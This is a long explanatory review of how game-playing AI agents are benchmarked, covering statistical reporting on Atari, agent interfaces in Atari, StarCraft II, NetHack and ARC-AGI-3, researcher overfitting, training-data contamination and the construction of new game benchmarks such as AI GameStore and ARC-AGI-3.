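- Report an interval instead of a single number. For each game, draw as many runs as the study has, at random and with repeats allowed. Compute the summary statistic over all the games, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Statisticians call this a stratified bootstrap.
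- Use the interquartile mean over all runs on all games, because it gives much narrower intervals than the median and, unlike the mean, is hardly affected by a few huge scores.
- Plot the score distribution, counting every run separately.
- Add the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. In the worked example it is 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B, so this figure exposes the failures that the interquartile mean leaves out.
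- Report the probability that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen game.

They released the methods as a software library called rliable and used them to check older claims. On the full Atari benchmark, one algorithm had been reported to have a better median score than Rainbow, but the intervals for the two medians overlapped heavily. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, one method had only a 40–50% chance of beating an earlier method that its developers said it improved on.

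Researchers disagree somewhat about how well these remedies work. Agarwal and colleagues found their intervals reliable with 10 runs per game, though too narrow with 3. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, were less optimistic. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small classic test problems about 334,000 times each, treated the results as the true scores, and checked how often intervals from small samples missed them. The intervals became reliable only at somewhere between 10 and 100 runs, depending on how the problems were weighted. They used the plain mean because it includes an algorithm's worst results, but it needs more data. They concluded that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation and should not be the only evidence for an algorithm. Benchmarking also does not explain why an algorithm worked.

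The first few extra runs help a lot. In *CRAX* (2026), which covers simulated safety tasks rather than video games, the average interval shrank by about three-quarters between two runs and five, then narrowed only slowly on most tasks. Three runs were not enough to settle the order of the methods.

An agent can have a narrow confidence interval around its average score and still learn unreliably. The interval shrinks as researchers add runs, but the spread between individual runs does not. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) propose reporting that spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of runs, divided by the range of scores on the task. They ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. On average, Rainbow's 5th-percentile run outscored DQN's 95th-percentile run, but its spread was almost as large, at 14% of the range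 against 17%. They suggest 5% as a reasonable figure. The spread would matter more than the average to someone who can train an agent only once.

### Five games instead of 57

Cost is also why researchers test on only some of the Atari games, and until recently each group chose its own subset. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) estimated that a single run of the Rainbow algorithm on all 57 standard games would cost between $10,670 and $35,759. Of 17 algorithms with full results on a leading website, 16 came from Google or DeepMind.

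*Atari-5: Distilling the Arcade Learning Environment down to Five Games* looks for a small set of games that predicts the full result. It uses published scores for 62 algorithms, human-normalised and converted to logarithms so that games with huge scores don't dominate. For every set of five games, it fits a weighted sum of the five scores to the algorithms' medians over all the games, then keeps the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fit. The chosen games are *Battle Zone*, *Double Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Q\*bert*. Together they explain 98.4% of the variation in the logarithm of the median, with a typical error of about 10%, and take less than a tenth of the computation needed for all the games. The seven games in the first DQN paper explain only 75.6%, less than *Name This Game* alone.

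The method works because many Atari games test much the same skills. *Alien* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, both maze chases, had the most closely matched scores of any pair. So a plain average over 57 games counts some skills several times. Jordan and colleagues discuss avoiding this by letting an imaginary opponent choose how much each game counts, so that no algorithm can come first through a lucky choice of weights.

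Aitchison and colleagues then applied their formula to a paper they had not used to fit it. The estimates were too low by 19% on average, but by similar amounts for each algorithm. After they rescaled everything to Rainbow's result, the average error was 7%, and only one pair of algorithms swapped places. The five games are therefore better for comparing algorithms than for estimating a full score. They predict poorly how an agent will do on games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore a long way to find them. *Double Dunk* and *Q\*bert* are also awkward choices, because one odd score matters a great deal in a set of only five games. Doing nothing once beat every learner at *Double Dunk*, and *Q\*bert* has the bug that gave one agent close to a million points.

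In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically depending on the subset. Castro, who was one of Agarwal's co-authors, now recommends paying less attention to aggregate scores and analysing results game by game, to find out which kinds of game an algorithm improves and why. He also wants researchers to go back to tuning on one set of games and testing on another, as the ALE paper did, which has become less common.

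### Current practice

Research on learning agents now largely follows the 2021 recommendations. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical in reporting human-normalised scores, the interquartile mean and 95% intervals, computed with rliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the same measures and adds a second version of the score with expert players as the reference.

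Tests of language models have no common scoring standard yet. Ying and colleagues take a geometric mean over three runs per game, and the top six of their seven models were too close to separate statistically. The ARC Prize Foundation compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level of ARC-AGI-3 with the number a fairly good human needed, for example the third-fastest of five people who finished. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well language-model agents learn from repeated attempts, divides scores by a reference value for each game and averages across games. It runs three independent trials per game and reports the average score, the best score and the improvement from early to late attempts. Reporting improvement makes sense for a test of learning, since an agent that starts well and never improves could otherwise rank first.

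Papers still commonly use three runs per game, but now add an interval. *MHWA* reports an interquartile mean of 0.884 from its three runs, with a 95% interval from 0.736 to 1.031. The interval includes 1, the human reference, so these runs can't show whether the agent is above or below it. Intervals based on only three runs also tend to be too narrow.

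## What the agent sees and how it acts

Two agents can earn the same score on the same game after solving different problems, because one may have worked from the screen image while the other received a list of every object's position. Vinyals and colleagues had something like the screen image in mind when they wrote that games produce rich streams of data that are "ideal inputs for deep networks".

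Older research tasks gave an agent much less information to process. In cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent receives only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The task's designer has already chosen these four numbers as the ones that matter. An Atari agent that plays from the screen receives 160 × 210 = 33,600 coloured pixels. It has to learn, for example, that a few of them form a moving ball and that most of the rest are background. Deep neural networks suit this work because they learn which patterns to look for. Their image-processing layers also apply each pattern detector at every position, so what a network learns about an enemy on the left of the screen also works for one on the right.

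Rich observations matter mainly to learning agents. The first ALE planners searched inside the emulator, so they did not need the screen image.

### Atari's screen and memory

The first ALE learners didn't work directly from pixels either. Their algorithm could only add up weighted yes-or-no features, so Bellemare and colleagues needed code that turned each screen into such features. The simplest version, called Basic, divided the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each, giving 28,672 features. BASS cut the palette to 8 colours and added every pairwise combination of features. DISCO tried to detect objects, sort them into classes, and record each one's position and speed. It finished well behind the other learners. It did reasonably well on the five games the researchers had used for tuning but much worse on new ones, which suggests that code tuned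 to detect objects in a few games may not work in others.

The RAM agent read the console's 128 bytes of working memory instead of the screen image, which takes up about 230 times as much space. The game computes its picture from that memory and the fixed code on the cartridge, so the memory holds nearly everything that changes during play. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that the RAM agent did not beat the agents that used the screen. They suggested that the image carries structure that is hard to extract from the memory's bits.

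A made-up case shows how that could happen. Suppose one byte stores the column of the player's ship. When the ship moves from column 127 to column 128, the byte changes from 01111111 to 10000000, so all eight bits flip although the ship has moved only one pixel on the screen. A learner that attaches weights to single bits and pairs of bits has trouble treating those two positions as neighbours. The result shows that a rich input can be easier to learn from than a compact one with much the same information. It applies to that kind of learner, though, and doesn't show that memory is always the worse input. Even with that learner, RAM was far ahead of BASS at *Boxing*.

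### How an agent sees motion

A single frame of *Pong* shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. The ball could be about to hit the agent's paddle or have just left it, and the right move depends on which. The BASS feature set recorded only which colours were where on the current screen, so its features were the same in both cases.

A single frame doesn't show how things are moving, so agents are usually given several recent frames together as one observation, which is called frame stacking. DQN shrank each frame to an 84 × 84 greyscale image and stacked the last four. If the ball is in column 40 of the first image and columns 44, 48 and 52 of the next three, the agent can learn that it is moving right at a steady speed. Two images are enough to show direction and speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing. DQN held each action for four frames and looked at every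 fourth frame, so its four images spanned 12 frames of the game, or a fifth of a second.

Besides stacking frames, DQN merged each sampled frame with the one before it, keeping the higher value at each pixel. This was needed because some Atari games draw certain objects only on every other frame, so a program that samples every fourth frame might never see them. The games did this because the console could show few moving objects at once. DQN's conversion to grey also lost information, since objects of different colours but equal brightness look the same.

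A stack of recent frames shows nothing older than its first frame. In *StarCraft II*, a scout may find the enemy's base several minutes before the player attacks it, and no practical stack goes back that far. An agent that must remember such things needs another form of memory, such as a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.

### StarCraft II's feature layers

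People play *StarCraft II* in an angled three-dimensional view, so units look smaller towards the top of the screen. The original release of SC2LE replaced this picture with feature layers, which are flat maps drawn from directly above. Each map records one property at every point, such as the type of unit there, its owner, its remaining health, or whether the player can currently see that spot. One set covers the area on the player's screen in detail, and another covers the whole battlefield coarsely. The agent also receives the numbers a human player would see on the display, including its stocks of minerals and gas. It doesn't get the sound, but the interface passes on important notifications.

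Feature layers remove much of the visual work in StarCraft II. An agent that uses them doesn't have to learn what a marine looks like or how to tell its own marines from the enemy's, because the layers give each unit's type and owner. It still has to move the camera, send out scouts and work out what a group of units is doing.

The maps also don't quite match what a human sees. Every pixel covers the same amount of ground, so the agent sees a little more at the front of the view than a person does and a little less at the back. Some actions in recordings of human games therefore have no exact equivalent in the agent's interface. To check that the feature layers were not a serious handicap, Vinyals and colleagues tried playing from them. At a resolution of 64 × 64 or more, a person could still select and control single Zerglings, which are among the smallest units in the game.

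### Compound actions

SC2LE simplifies the controls as well. To move a selected unit, a human player presses M, may hold Shift to queue the order behind earlier ones, and clicks on a destination. SC2LE combines these steps into one function, move_screen(queued, screen), where queued is yes or no and screen is a point. There are about 300 such functions, with 13 types of argument. At every step the interface lists the available functions, as a panel on the screen does for human players.

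The figure of about 10^8 possible actions comes from counting each combination of arguments as a separate action. To select units by drawing a rectangle, the agent chooses two opposite corners and whether to add to the units already selected. On a 64 × 64 map, each corner can be any of 4,096 points, so this function alone allows 2 × 4,096² actions, or about 34 million. On an 84 × 84 map, it allows almost exactly 100 million.

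The choice is easier than that number suggests because many of the rectangles are equivalent, since moving a corner by one pixel usually selects the same units. An agent can also choose the function first and then each argument in turn, which replaces one choice among 10^8 with a few choices among hundreds. Even so, an agent that starts by acting at random very rarely selects its army and sends it somewhere useful, whereas a random Atari agent fires its cannon every few frames.

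Several earlier interfaces let a program give orders to each unit separately, without a camera or a mouse. Vinyals and colleagues chose to imitate the human controls because that made it easier to learn from recordings of human games and kept the agent from issuing more orders per minute than a person could manage. They added that the designers had balanced the game around these controls, so that a player has to divide attention between the army, the economy and the overall plan. A program that can command every unit at once doesn't have to divide its attention this way, so it is in effect playing a different game.

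### Letters and coloured cells

*NetHack* has almost no graphics to simplify. The dungeon appears on a text screen of 24 rows and 80 columns, with @ for the player and letters for the monsters. Colour distinguishes monsters that share a letter, so a white d is a dog and a brown d is a jackal. The usual research interface, the NetHack Learning Environment, can also supply the map as numbers, with a separate number for every kind of monster, object and terrain, so the agent doesn't have to tell dogs from jackals by colour. It still has to interpret the messages at the top of the screen, such as "You hear water falling on coins", which means that there is a fountain somewhere on the level. The controls are lower-level than those of SC2LE, since drinking a potion takes one key press for the command and another for the potion.

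ARC-AGI-3 uses 64 × 64 grids with 16 colours and no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. The agent has up to five keys, an undo action and the option to click a cell, for a maximum of 6 + 4,096 = 4,102 possible actions. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the interface shows whether clicking is available, but not which cells respond to it. Nothing moves between turns. If an action starts an animation, the agent receives the whole sequence of frames, so it doesn't need frame stacking to see motion.

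These interfaces leave different amounts of work to the agent, so "plays Atari" and "plays *StarCraft*" are incomplete descriptions of what an agent can do. A high score at *Space Invaders* is evidence that the agent can find moving objects in an image only if it played from the screen, though an agent that reads the console's memory may have equally good tactics. An agent that plays *StarCraft II* well from feature layers has shown that it can manage an economy and an army, but not that it could recognise either on a monitor.

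### The dispute over perception in ARC-AGI-3

For language models, the form of the observation also matters because the same grid can reach them as text or as an image. As text, the grid becomes one long row of numbers. If the cells are listed row by row, the cell to the right comes one place later and the cell directly below 64 places later, although both are adjacent on the screen. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), who studied the earlier, non-interactive ARC puzzles, hypothesized that text flattens the layout in this way. They also suggested that images keep the layout but blur details when a vision model's image patches don't line up with the cells.

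Two accounts from 2026 disagree about how much this matters in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to test reasoning instead of perception, and claims that reading the frames does not limit the strongest models of the day. Its main evidence is a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a harness (the software around a model) written by a team at Duke University. On a variant of one game, TR87, the model scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation reasoned that a model that can nearly complete TR87 must be able to read its frames.

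This shows that the frames contain enough information and that the model can use it with help from the Duke harness, which let it run Python code over its past observations and actions. A few lines of code can find every blue cell in a grid without a mistake, so the result doesn't show that the model could read the frames unaided. The harness may have improved the model's memory, its perception or both.

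ARC Prize's study of recorded games, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is better evidence because it follows the models' reasoning. It covers 160 replays and reasoning traces. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the container and then pour to reproduce the target. In the most common type of failure, as here, a model correctly described what an action did but drew the wrong rule from it or none.

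Later scores also support ARC Prize's view that models can read the frames well enough to play. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model reached 99.9% on the semi-private games in September 2026, when its harness kept its reasoning from one turn to the next.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues the opposing case, that perception, not planning, determines scores. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 in four forms. A person needs about ten actions to finish the level.

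| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The grid as 4,096 integers | 200–300, without finishing |
| The grid as an image | 12–24 |
| The image and a description of its terrain, gauges and colours | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 |

The large gap between the first two rows fits the hypothesis about flattened text, but Banwait ran each version only once, on one level of one game. On a harder level of ls20, the model ran out of actions when it had only screenshots, but finished in six actions when it also had a briefing on what the objects did and how they depended on each other. Players of ARC-AGI-3 are supposed to discover those things for themselves, so the second experiment tested the benefit of knowing the rules more than the benefit of seeing clearly.

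Banwait then built an agent called Sarbloh, whose code analyses each frame before the model receives it. The code presents some findings as facts, for example that two shapes are identical after a quarter turn, or that the player can reach an object in six steps. It presents others as guesses, each with a quick test, such as pressing an arrow key to see if the square that is probably the player moves. Using the opening frames of two games, Banwait compared nine ways of presenting a frame, scoring each out of 28 for how well it conveyed such things as the player, the goal and the winning plan. The best scored 25 and a plain text listing scored 3. However, Banwait knew which version was which while scoring, and the games had been used to develop the system.

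On 23 other games, the code recovered the exact grid every time, but it correctly guessed which object was the player in only 6 of 14 games with keyboard controls, and the effects of the keys in only 1 of 16. An agent can compute shapes and distances from a frame, but it usually has to act to find out what the objects are for.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison on whole games is a pair of runs on the 25 public games. Without the briefing, the agent received an image and a grid of letters and cleared 143 of 183 levels. With the briefing, it cleared 138 but used fewer actions on the levels it finished, and its average score rose from 59.4 to 63.5. The runs also differed in length, memory settings and safeguards. Banwait rightly declines to call the difference "a measured effect of perception", but that is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim. If perception governed the results,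 the agent without the briefing should have struggled far more than it did.

Banwait also attributes 72% of the points lost in the run without the briefing to mistaken perception. This is the share lost on levels the agent never cleared, including those it never reached because it was stuck earlier. Banwait infers the cause from the agent's reasoning. The agent changed its stated goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it cleared. It may have misread the picture, but it could equally have seen the objects correctly and drawn the wrong conclusions about them.

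With the briefing on, Sarbloh scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, up from 10.98 for the best earlier version, though that update also changed its memory. In December, Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reported 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an agent built on the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and run on the same type of graphics card with the same nine-hour limit. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single component, so changes other than a better view of the board could clearly raise scores a lot.

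The foundation and Banwait disagree partly because they define perception differently. The foundation means reading what is in the frame, while Banwait also includes understanding what the objects do. When GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for the brick-breaking game *Breakout*, the foundation blamed a misleading analogy from training data, but Banwait's definition would make it a failure of perception. In the narrower sense, the foundation is right about the strongest models of late 2026. Banwait's experiments make it plausible that the format of a frame matters a great deal to some models, but they don't show that it matters more than planning.

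Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separate perception from reasoning more cleanly. They argue that models fail the older puzzles mainly at perception. They have a model describe each image separately in words, then have a model reason from the descriptions. The model describing an image sees no others, so its description, unlike Banwait's briefing on ls20, can't include the rule that connects them. An equivalent test for ARC-AGI-3 would keep the model, memory and tools fixed and change only the form of the frame, over many games and repeated runs. Neither the foundation nor Banwait has run one.

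## Difficulty set by outside designers

Unlike the ARC Prize Foundation, most researchers who build a game testbed borrow games that studios made to sell. Vinyals and colleagues counted this as the third advantage of games, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. Designers made the games difficult and interesting for human players, without any AI method in mind.
2. Researchers who adopt such a game therefore cannot adjust its difficulty to suit their own method.
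3. So a method that plays the game well gives better evidence of ability than a method that does well on a task its own developers wrote.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that what is hard for people is reasonably hard for programs and that the program did not learn the solution before the test.

The worry is mainly that researchers who design their own tests may fit them to their own agents without meaning to. Suppose a researcher builds a planner that looks ten moves ahead and tries it on home-made mazes. It fails in mazes with dead ends fifteen moves deep. The researcher decides that such mazes are unnatural, drops them and publishes results for the rest, so the finished test suits the planner. A researcher who uses *Space Invaders* can't do this, because the game's designer already decided how the invaders move.

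### Tasks that researchers wrote

Bellemare and colleagues had the research competitions of the time in mind when they asked for tasks from an independent party. The Reinforcement Learning Competition still relied on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Acrobot, in which a jointed arm has to swing itself up. Researchers already knew both tasks well, and that familiarity might explain much of a good result. Bellemare and colleagues raised this concern but did not measure the effect.

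Howe and Dahlman (2011), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, which first appeared in 2002, studied classical planners. These programs receive a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Typical problems involve stacking blocks or delivering packages, and a family of problems that share the same actions is called a domain. The developers meant their planners to be general. Howe and Dahlman asked them which domains they had used during development, then compared each planner's results on those domains with its results on all the others.

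Eight of the nine planners in this comparison did significantly better on their development domains. Howe and Dahlman used letters for the planners, to keep attention off individual systems. Four of them show the range:

| Planner | Problems solved in its development domains | Problems solved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| H | 52 of 61 (85%) | 234 of 889 (26%) |
| J | 114 of 138 (83%) | 388 of 1,337 (29%) |
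| A | 48 of 104 (46%) | 207 of 1,233 (17%) |
| C | 30 of 30 (100%) | 549 of 565 (97%) |

Planner C is the exception, and it solved so many problems that there was almost no room for a gap. The counts leave out problems on which a planner ran out of time. Howe and Dahlman concluded that the developers had tailored the other eight planners, intentionally or not, to particular kinds of problem. Tailoring may not explain the whole gap, since developers probably prefer to work on problems that planners of the day can solve. Howe and Dahlman also warned that the developers' lists were short and probably incomplete. Even so, the difference between 85% and 26% is so large that testing a planner only on its development problems would have been badly misleading.

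A second experiment shows how a task's author can favour a method without knowing it. Howe and Dahlman took problems from a 2000 planning competition and made ten versions of each by shuffling the order in which the file listed the actions and their preconditions. The problems themselves stayed the same, yet the shuffling affected every planner. For the most sensitive planners, about 40% of the problems were solvable in some orders but not in others. An outside designer also makes arbitrary choices like these, but has no favourite algorithm, so the choices don't systematically help one method.

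### What researchers still decide

Researchers who use an existing game do not control its rules, but they still choose the game. Bellemare and colleagues drew ALE's 50 test games at random, which kept them from picking games that suited their agents. Vinyals and colleagues used a single game. The choice matters because, as Castro found, the ranking of two Atari agents can change with the subset of games.

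Choosing test domains at random prevents favouritism, but the rankings still depend heavily on which domains are drawn. Howe and Dahlman drew domains at random, ranked 13 planners by how many problems they solved, and repeated this ten times. When each draw contained five domains, only 27% of pairs of planners kept the same order in all ten draws. With 30 domains, half of those available, the figure rose to 56%.

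Researchers can also simplify a game. Bellemare and colleagues describe a program from 2008 that found the best way to play *Pitfall!* within one episode, but it played a restricted version, with object detection written specially for that game. Another program, from 2010, learned a restricted version of *Frogger*. Both games were commercial, but researchers largely set the difficulty of the versions these programs played. Researchers also decided what each of the seven mini-games in the StarCraft II Learning Environment contains and what earns a reward. The mini-games are useful for finding out which part of the full game defeats an agent, but only the full game has the advantage of difficulty set by outside designers.

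Researchers can also adjust a game's settings. Many Atari games give the player several lives. Mnih's group ended each training episode when the agent lost a life, to teach it to avoid dying, while episodes in the ALE paper ran to game over. Machado and colleagues note that ending early can make an agent worse, and that researchers commonly compare results obtained under the two rules as if the rules were the same. They recommend using only the game-over signal, so that researchers add as little game-specific knowledge as possible. They also extended ALE to support its games' extra modes and difficulty levels, which gives researchers more variants without writing their own.

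### Tuning the method to the game

The second step of the argument has a more serious gap. Researchers who can't change a game to suit their method can still tune the method to that game, which is just as misleading.

Learning agents have many settings that a person chooses, such as how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, how often it tries a random action, and how heavily it discounts later rewards. Bellemare and colleagues chose these settings using only their five tuning games, which exposed the weakness of DISCO, their object-detecting agent. If they had tuned on all 55 games, DISCO might have looked like a respectable general method.

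Later researchers did not always tune their agents on different games from the ones they used for testing. Machado and colleagues reported that some chose their settings using the entire suite of Atari games, and some chose different settings for each game. They thought agents should ideally face new problems but considered this impractical, and they warned that methods could come to fit the 60 or so games in the standard suite.

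Choosing settings game by game inflates scores even when no setting is better than the others. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings on a game, and luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 10% of the average. The best of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning setting will appear to improve the score by about 19%. Rerunning that setting with new random numbers removes this inflation, but finding out whether it works on games outside the suite requires testing it on a game that wasn't used for tuning.

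The same problem now affects the software around language models. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three public ARC-AGI-3 games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Results ranged from near-perfect play on some games to none on others. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. A high score on published games is therefore weak evidence of skill when developers have had time to study them.

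### Hard for people and hard for programs

Commercial designers balance a game for human vision, dexterity and patience. A program has different strengths and weaknesses, so an opening meant to be easy or a level meant to be hard may not be easy or hard for the program.

In the ALE experiments, the planner UCT averaged 290,700 points in *Asterix*, against 620 for the human beginner. UCT can try out the next few seconds before choosing a move, which makes dodging and collecting easy. But neither of the two planners got the highest score in *Freeway*, *Private Eye*, *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Venture*, where rewards are rare. In *Freeway*, the chicken earns its first point only after it has crossed the whole road. A person immediately guesses that the chicken should cross, but a planner that searches only a short way ahead finds no points whichever move it tries.

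Games made by outside designers are useful because their difficulty hasn't been fitted to the researchers' method. But a game that is harder for people doesn't necessarily demand more of a machine, and researchers can't tell from an agent's failure alone whether it lacks something basic or only background knowledge that every human player brings.

### Agents that have read about the game

A conventional learning agent that starts from random settings knows nothing about *Space Invaders* before it plays. Language models, however, have trained on a large part of the public internet, including walkthroughs, wikis, forum posts and sometimes the source code of popular games. A game made by outside designers can therefore still be familiar to the model, a problem researchers call contamination. Knowing a game in advance isn't cheating, since human players read guides too, but it changes what a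 score means. A model that follows a remembered walkthrough has not shown that it can work out an unfamiliar game.

Some of the clearest evidence of contamination comes from the foundation's older puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The puzzle files store each colour as a digit. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC or say which digit stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model could hardly have guessed this, so its training data must have contained a good deal of ARC material.

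The example shows exposure but not how many points the model gained from it. The model could not simply have memorised the answers to the private test puzzles, because those puzzles were not public. But a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles of the same type and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning, in a loop that can run to millions of puzzles. With enough practice puzzles, hardly any private puzzle is unfamiliar. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the leading models, by accident or on purpose, but its evidence for the loop is indirect.

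Evidence about commercial games is thinner. In SpeedrunBench, Fujinuma and colleagues compared *Pokémon* with its little-known relative *Tuxemon*, but the results were too noisy to show how much knowledge of *Pokémon* helped. A better test would change a famous game's names, pictures and levels, keep its rules, and run the same model on both versions many times. The difference in score would estimate how much recognising the game helps. It could be negative, since a model may apply a remembered strategy where it doesn't apply, as GPT-5.5 did when it mistook an ARC-AGI-3 game for *Breakout*.

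### AI GameStore: rebuilding popular games

Two teams have tried to supply new games, which Machado and colleagues considered impractical. Ying and colleagues kept the ideas of commercial designers and replaced everything else. They argue that people invent games partly to practise the skills that life requires, so the whole range of human games is a good sample of human abilities. They would have liked to test models on the original games, but listed five obstacles. The table shows how their AI GameStore deals with each one.

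| Obstacle to using the originals | What AI GameStore does |
|---|---|
| Copyright keeps commercial games out of a public benchmark | A language model writes new code from a description of the game |
| Games run on different engines, operating systems and interfaces | Every game runs in a web browser and uses only the keyboard |
| Privacy rules restrict the use of players' data | The researchers recruited their own players and recorded them |
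| Real-time games don't wait for slow models | Every game can pause |
| Models may have trained on material about the games | The code is new, and 90 of the 100 games are private |

The researchers started with 7,500 entries from the App Store charts, the top 100 games in each of five categories in 15 countries, and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each game's suitability. A suitable game had to be playable within a few minutes, possible to write in JavaScript, and scorable with a number, and it could not require specialist knowledge, as poker does. This left 100 games.

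Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a first version of each game from a specification that required several levels of increasing difficulty and enough lives for a player to learn from mistakes. A language model then wrote test scripts, looked for bugs and fixed them. Finally, a person played the game and typed complaints or requests, and the model revised the code until that person was satisfied. This took 4.7 rounds of feedback on average, and making a game took about half an hour from start to finish.

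To check the copies, Ying and colleagues showed people clips and asked how similar they were to the original game. On a scale of 0 to 100, the mechanics scored 85.6 when the clip showed the right original and 16.8 when it showed another game. The copies are therefore faithful, which supports their link to real games but leaves a risk of contamination, because a model that has read how to win the original has more or less read how to win the copy. New code protects against memorised levels and exact sequences of moves, but strategies from the original still apply.

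For the comparison with people, 106 participants each played ten games for two minutes per game, so each game had about ten or eleven players. The seven models also played each game for two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second. At each pause, a model received the game's description, recent screenshots and its own notes, and returned key presses for the next second, divided into five slices.

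The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, a figure that partly reflects the floor value in the average. All the models took more than ten times as long as the people did. They beat the median player on a handful of easy casual games where carrying out a simple strategy quickly was enough. They did worst on games that call for memory, planning or working out hidden rules. Reaction time was probably not the main obstacle, even though play was divided into only five slices a second, because the models did about equally badly on puzzles and turn-based games.

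The ten public games may be an imperfect guide to the private ones. Ying and colleagues found that the two sets were similar in overall difficulty and model performance. But when their annotators rated how much planning each game requires, on a scale from 0 to 5, the public games averaged 2.20 and the full set 0.95. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on the public games and third on all 100, though the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

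AI GameStore loses much of the independence that made commercial games attractive as tests. Outside designers supplied the themes and rules but did not set the difficulty. A studio may spend months adjusting its levels after watching people play. For AI GameStore, a language model wrote the levels, and the researchers did all the refinement and decided when each game was good enough. Participants rated the copies 52 out of 100 for fun, which suggests that the copies lost some of what made the originals popular, although store ratings use a different scale and different raters. The suitability filter also favours short, simple games, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the collection so far covers only casual ones.

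Two model families also had a possible conflict of interest. A Claude model wrote the games and another Claude model played them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash helped choose the games and was one of the seven players. The results give no sign that either family benefited, because the top six models were too close to separate. It would still be sensible to build the next version with a model that isn't taking the test.

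### ARC-AGI-3: a studio that writes new games

The ARC Prize Foundation went further and set up a studio whose developers wrote puzzles from scratch, each usually working on three or four at a time. They found that inventing a new game was often harder than programming it. Every game had to rely only on what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as basic geometry, simple physics, and the understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The foundation banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a four-character name like *ls20*, because a descriptive title might reveal the goal. The organiser of the 1998 planning competition had similarly disguised delivery problems with meaningless names.

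The foundation also wanted its games to differ from existing video games and from each other, and it devised a test for the second requirement. Let L(A) and L(B) be the lengths of two programs that each solve one game, and L(A,B) the length of a single program that solves both. The foundation treats the games as too similar if

L(A,B) ≤ ½ · [L(A) + L(B)].

The test is based on the idea that two games with the same underlying logic share most of their solution. Taken literally, it rejects only near-duplicates. If each game needs a 100-line program, the foundation would reject the pair only if 100 lines or fewer were enough for both. A pair whose joint solution took 120 lines would pass, even though the games had 80% of their logic in common. Any further variety among the games depends on the developers' judgement.

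A second group of checks looks for games that a program could win by luck. In one, a random player takes up to 50,000 steps and should not finish any level. In another, it takes a million steps and must not finish any level after the first. The foundation also maps each level as a network of situations linked by actions, and uses it to calculate the chance that random play wins, which should be no more than 1 in 10,000. The chance for the opening level of *ls20* is 1 in 355, but the foundation tolerates this in first levels because they serve as tutorials.

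These checks address a problem seen in a preview contest in the summer of 2025, where the two best entries worked largely by trying as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. The winner used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The final scoring also discourages trying many actions, because it rewards players who need few.

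The foundation tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Games that failed went back to their developers, who studied the recordings to see where people got stuck. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 games, and 135 games entered the benchmark.

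This process makes the gap between people and machines larger than it would be on an unfiltered set. Developers repaired or dropped games that people found too hard, and the random-play checks removed levels that a crude program could win. No similar filter removed games that both people and good programs find easy, but the foundation did run early tests with AI agents to help settle the design. The foundation says the test is meant to measure what people can still do more efficiently than machines, and a test built for that purpose is bound to show a gap at the start.

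Vinyals and colleagues worried about researchers who make a task easier for their own algorithm. The foundation has the opposite incentive, to make its games hard, because a benchmark that models solve on the first day is of little use to it. This bias does less harm when comparing two models, since both face the same games, than when someone draws conclusions about machines in general from a low score.

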